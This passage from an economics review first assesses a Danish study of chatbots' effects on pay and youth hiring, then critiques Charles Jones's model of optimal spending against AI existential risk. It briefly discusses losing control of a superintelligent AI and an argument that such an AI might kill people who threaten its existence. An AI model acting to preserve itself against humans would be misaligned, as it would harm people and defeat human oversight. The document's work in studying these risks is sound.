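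This bound treats workplaces without encouragement as unaffected by AI, although many of their workers use chatbots anyway. Encouragement raises the share of users by 36 percentage points, and about 60% of all respondents are users. If hiring depends on how many workers use chatbots, whatever the employer's policy, the worst case is 0.33 × 60/36, or 0.55 points, which is nearly the whole decline. The test therefore excludes less than the 0.14 implies, but the best estimate is still close to zero, so this is no evidence that chatbots caused the decline.

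A firm that hasn't adopted AI could also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. If firms with and without chatbots both did this, young people's share would fall equally at both, and the comparison would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such anticipation would push their estimates toward zero. They name these hiring freezes, along with the wider economy, as possible causes of the decline. Their finding therefore concerns firms that use chatbots, and leaves open whether expectations about AI are reducing young people's employment.

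### Other doubts about the null result

Nobody assigned workers to use chatbots at random, so ambitious people may have adopted them first, or people whose careers were stalling may have turned to them for help. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore ran a second comparison based only on employers' policies, which individual workers do not choose. Workers whose employers encourage chatbot use are much more likely to use chatbots, but their pay has not grown any faster. Employers' policies are not random either, but firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The early-career result also holds when the economists measure encouragement by colleagues' reports.

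Spillovers to non-users are harder to deal with. If chatbots cut the pay of everyone in marketing by 3%, the estimated effect would be zero because users and non-users would lose equally. Economists call this the "missing intercept", and Humlum and Vestergaard have three answers. The first is that the 11 occupations together have accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and pay in Denmark. This makes a large loss across all of them unlikely, though some groups within them can still lose work while the total holds steady, as the fall in early-career jobs shows.

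Their second answer comes from an economic model. A firm that uses chatbots can hurt workers at other firms if it expands and takes their customers, or if it bids for the same staff. Either would change pay or employment at the firm with the chatbots. Since neither pay nor employment has changed there, the model implies that the effect on everyone else is also close to zero. This reasoning is sound for competition between firms, but the model leaves out employers who act on what they expect AI to do. The third answer is that almost none of the workers who don't use chatbots report an effect on their pay. That is reassuring about people with jobs, but the survey didn't include graduates who were never hired.

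The same gap affects the survey more generally, because everyone invited in 2024 still worked in one of the 11 occupations that June. Anyone who had lost such a job and not found another was missing. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used the official records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces throughout the two years before ChatGPT, including those who later left. People from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use kept working as many hours as the rest and were no more likely to leave their occupation. Rates of hiring and departure also stayed similar at the two kinds of workplace. One gap remains, because a workplace that had got rid of all its customer support staff by June 2024 had nobody left in that occupation to invite.

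Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at daily users, people who had started by late 2023, people who saved more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot, and users whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training. None of these groups had gained or lost pay relative to non-users. This is the best evidence that the overall null result does not mask an effect among more serious users. But the results reflect the chatbots available by 2024 and may not hold for later ones.

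Those chatbots mostly responded only when someone typed a question, and in the economists' model, AI produces nothing unless a worker prompts it. AI agents can now carry out whole tasks with far less prompting. In the August 2026 version of the US payroll study, young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. The Danish records used so far end in December 2024, too early to test whether employers that adopt agents hire fewer people.

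## A model of how much to spend against existential risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, leaves today's chatbots aside and starts from AI so capable that it might kill everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), NBER working paper 33602, he takes it as given that companies will develop such AI and calculates what share of GDP should go toward making it safer. He has two dangers in mind. Someone could use AI to design a virus far worse than smallpox, or people could lose control of an AI much smarter than they are. (Jones had asked in his 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for growth of 10% a year, and his answers ranged from 33% to 2% or less, depending mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people.)

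### Covid-19 and the value of a life

Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% death rate also reflects the precautions people took, so the danger they were responding to was greater.

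His main argument relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount that governments will spend to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about $10 million when they write safety rules. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

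This is the most that people would pay to remove the risk completely. It counts only the interest that people alive today have in their own survival. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, even without giving special weight to the distant future.

### The spending rule

In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and mitigation spending for about ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or never does. Society should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth:

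1 = fall in risk per dollar × value of a life

Let s be the share of GDP spent on mitigation. Multiplying both sides by mitigation spending and dividing by consumption gives Jones's rule:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is now measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

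For a cautious case, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, which means spending 1% more would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. He calls the 0.01 plausible but has no evidence for it. In his January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

### The baseline and the simulations

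Jones also has to assume how spending reduces risk. He sets the risk without mitigation at 1% and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Another year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remains, and so on.

With these values, he finds that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

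| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

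More effective spending can lower the best amount, as in the fifth row, because society needs less of it.

Nobody has measured how far spending a year's GDP would lower the risk, and Jones's figures for this are all assumptions. He ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the part of that share that a year's GDP would remove from 0% to 99%. He also varied the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years.

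The optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them, zero in 33.1%, and between zero and 1% in the remaining 1.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65.1% is not the probability that heavy spending is right. If he had assumed that spending a year's GDP could remove at most 10% of the removable risk, many more simulations would have ended at zero.

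### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. To test for this, Jones first works out what it would be worth to remove all of the removable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so he lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 120 is 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. (The model treats GDP and consumption as the same.)

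He then multiplies this by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove and by the number of years of spending:

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

Society should spend nothing if the answer is below 1. The answer falls to 0.6 if the removable share is five times smaller, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

The 10 in this test looks like a mistake. Ten years of spending buy more safety than one year, but they also cost ten times as much, and the model counts only one year of the cost. This happens because Jones measures spending against ten years of GDP but the value of a life against one year of consumption.

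Something is wrong with the baseline result, in which society spends 15.8% of GDP a year to remove only a third of the 1% risk. Removing all of the risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is $10,000 a year for ten years, or about 12% of GDP a year.

Counting all ten years of the cost has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The 15.8% is then correct for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, the test gives 0.3 (or 0.42 without Jones's approximations), and the best amount to spend is zero. With his other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The amounts in the simulations would also fall.

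The cautious case still justifies spending, but less of it. The total is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person. Over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or $34 billion a year for the whole country. Spending stays above zero because a fixed effectiveness of 0.01 makes the first dollars extremely productive, whereas on the baseline curve they achieve very little.

Neither assumption is based on data, but there is a simpler way to judge the first dollars of spending. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. That seems possible in a field that has received little money so far, and the effect of spending a year's GDP is a poor guide to what an extra $1 billion would do.

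### Doubts about the size of the risk

After the correction, it matters much more whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Jones takes the 5% figure from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed doubts these answers in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides misdated 2023. He lists several reasons why people misjudge small probabilities and quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflect the outlook of people already worried about extinction. The questions also covered a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, and they asked about the next century or set no deadline. Jones needs the chance of dying within about ten years.

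Jones's best defense was that he assumed a risk of only 1%, far below the researchers' estimates. That defense fails if spending pays off only when the risk is above 2.4%. Justifying spending of several percent of GDP from the corrected baseline requires either a risk estimate close to the survey's or concern for future people as well.

Lashkari also questions the Covid-19 comparison, because the pandemic's deaths and costs were easy to identify, while both the danger from AI and the spending against it are vague. Jones doesn't need the comparison, since his calculations use the value of a statistical life. Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate mitigation and prevention, which is at least a precedent for spending around 1% of GDP against a long-term danger.

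Nobody knows which probability to use, and Lashkari points out that people may dislike this kind of uncertainty in itself. A government that prepares for the worst plausible probability would spend more than one that uses an average. Governments will also learn more about the danger as AI develops, which Jones's model leaves out because it treats spending as a one-time choice. This could be a reason to wait, or to pay for research now while there is time to use it.

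### Extinction and asteroids

Both of Jones's discussants ask whether human extinction is only as bad as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. It is for someone who cares only about their own survival, but for anyone who also cares about children or the future of humanity, extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can partly insure against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes them more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. If the risk is 1% per decade, this effect should be small, since it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point a year to the 1% discount rate Jones already uses. The effect would matter much more to someone who thinks extinction is likely.

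In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on the chapter, Yale economist Judith Chevalier looks at what governments actually pay, using NASA's asteroid defense as her example. An asteroid, like AI, could kill everyone, and no country can prevent that for its own citizens alone. She puts the risk of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million per year, or 24 in a million over ten years. She guesses that NASA's program, which successfully tested deflecting an asteroid in 2022, has halved this risk. Across 340 million people, a reduction of 12 in a million saves about 4,100 expected lives. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, that is around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. Using her figure in Jones's test for zero spending gives 0.3, even with the extra factor of ten, so society would spend nothing on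 AI risk.

The low figure may reflect a cheap solution more than a low value of life. If $3 billion is enough to halve the danger, a government that values each life at $10 million has no reason to pay more for the same result. The test is whether it turned down further protection at a good price. The figure also depends on a guess about how much NASA's program reduced the risk. If the program had cut the risk by 5% instead of 50%, the implied value would be $7.5 million. Chevalier allows for such errors but still thinks spending is low by the usual standards, even though only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey opposed asteroid defense by NASA.

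She describes Jones's call for significant investment as seemingly "incontrovertible", but her evidence is more about what governments will do than what they should do. She expects countries to rely on one another's efforts. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defense, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that holds back its own AI companies for safety gives others a chance to profit by taking more risk.

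### If safety means slowing down

Jones treats mitigation spending as separate from AI development, so national income stays the same no matter how cautious society is. Lashkari objects that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it develops. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference, thinks that dramatically slowing the improvement of AI is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and that this slowdown won't happen because AI is too valuable.

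A slowdown can still fit into the model. The 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 comparison was lost output, and society could likewise "spend" 1% of GDP on safety by accepting 1% less output from AI. In his August 2025 slides, Jones lists slowing down as a possible strategy, along with concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. But his 2025 model omits two effects of a slowdown. Slower growth would reduce output by more each year it continued, and people would die because of lost medical advances.

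Gans also argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to kill people who find it valuable, since they would not threaten its existence. This argument applies only to an AI that kills in self-defense. It does not cover people who use AI to make a virus, and Gans wants malicious users to get more attention.

### Present spending and Jones's later view

Jones still holds his main conclusion. He told Stanford's business school in an interview (Gilson, 2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He sees the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because stopping alone would change little. He could not make policy recommendations in the NBER volume, but in the interview he suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, as well as international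 agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he calls spending $100 billion a year easy to justify and notes that the simple calculation from the value of a life ignores how effective the spending is. His NBER essay of the same name gives a reason not to wait, which is that AI's harms can come before its benefits. Bottlenecks of the kind Benjamin Jones describes delay the benefits, but a malicious user needs to break only one link, such as the financial system or the security of a virology lab.

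Actual spending is far below all of these figures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, lists philanthropic funders who gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or about 0.006% of US GDP. The 2026 total leaves out spending by governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, counts some money twice, and includes $1 billion from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, for catastrophic risks of all kinds. The 2026 total would have to grow 18-fold to reach the $34 billion a year of the corrected cautious case, and more than 50-fold to reach Jones's $100 billion.
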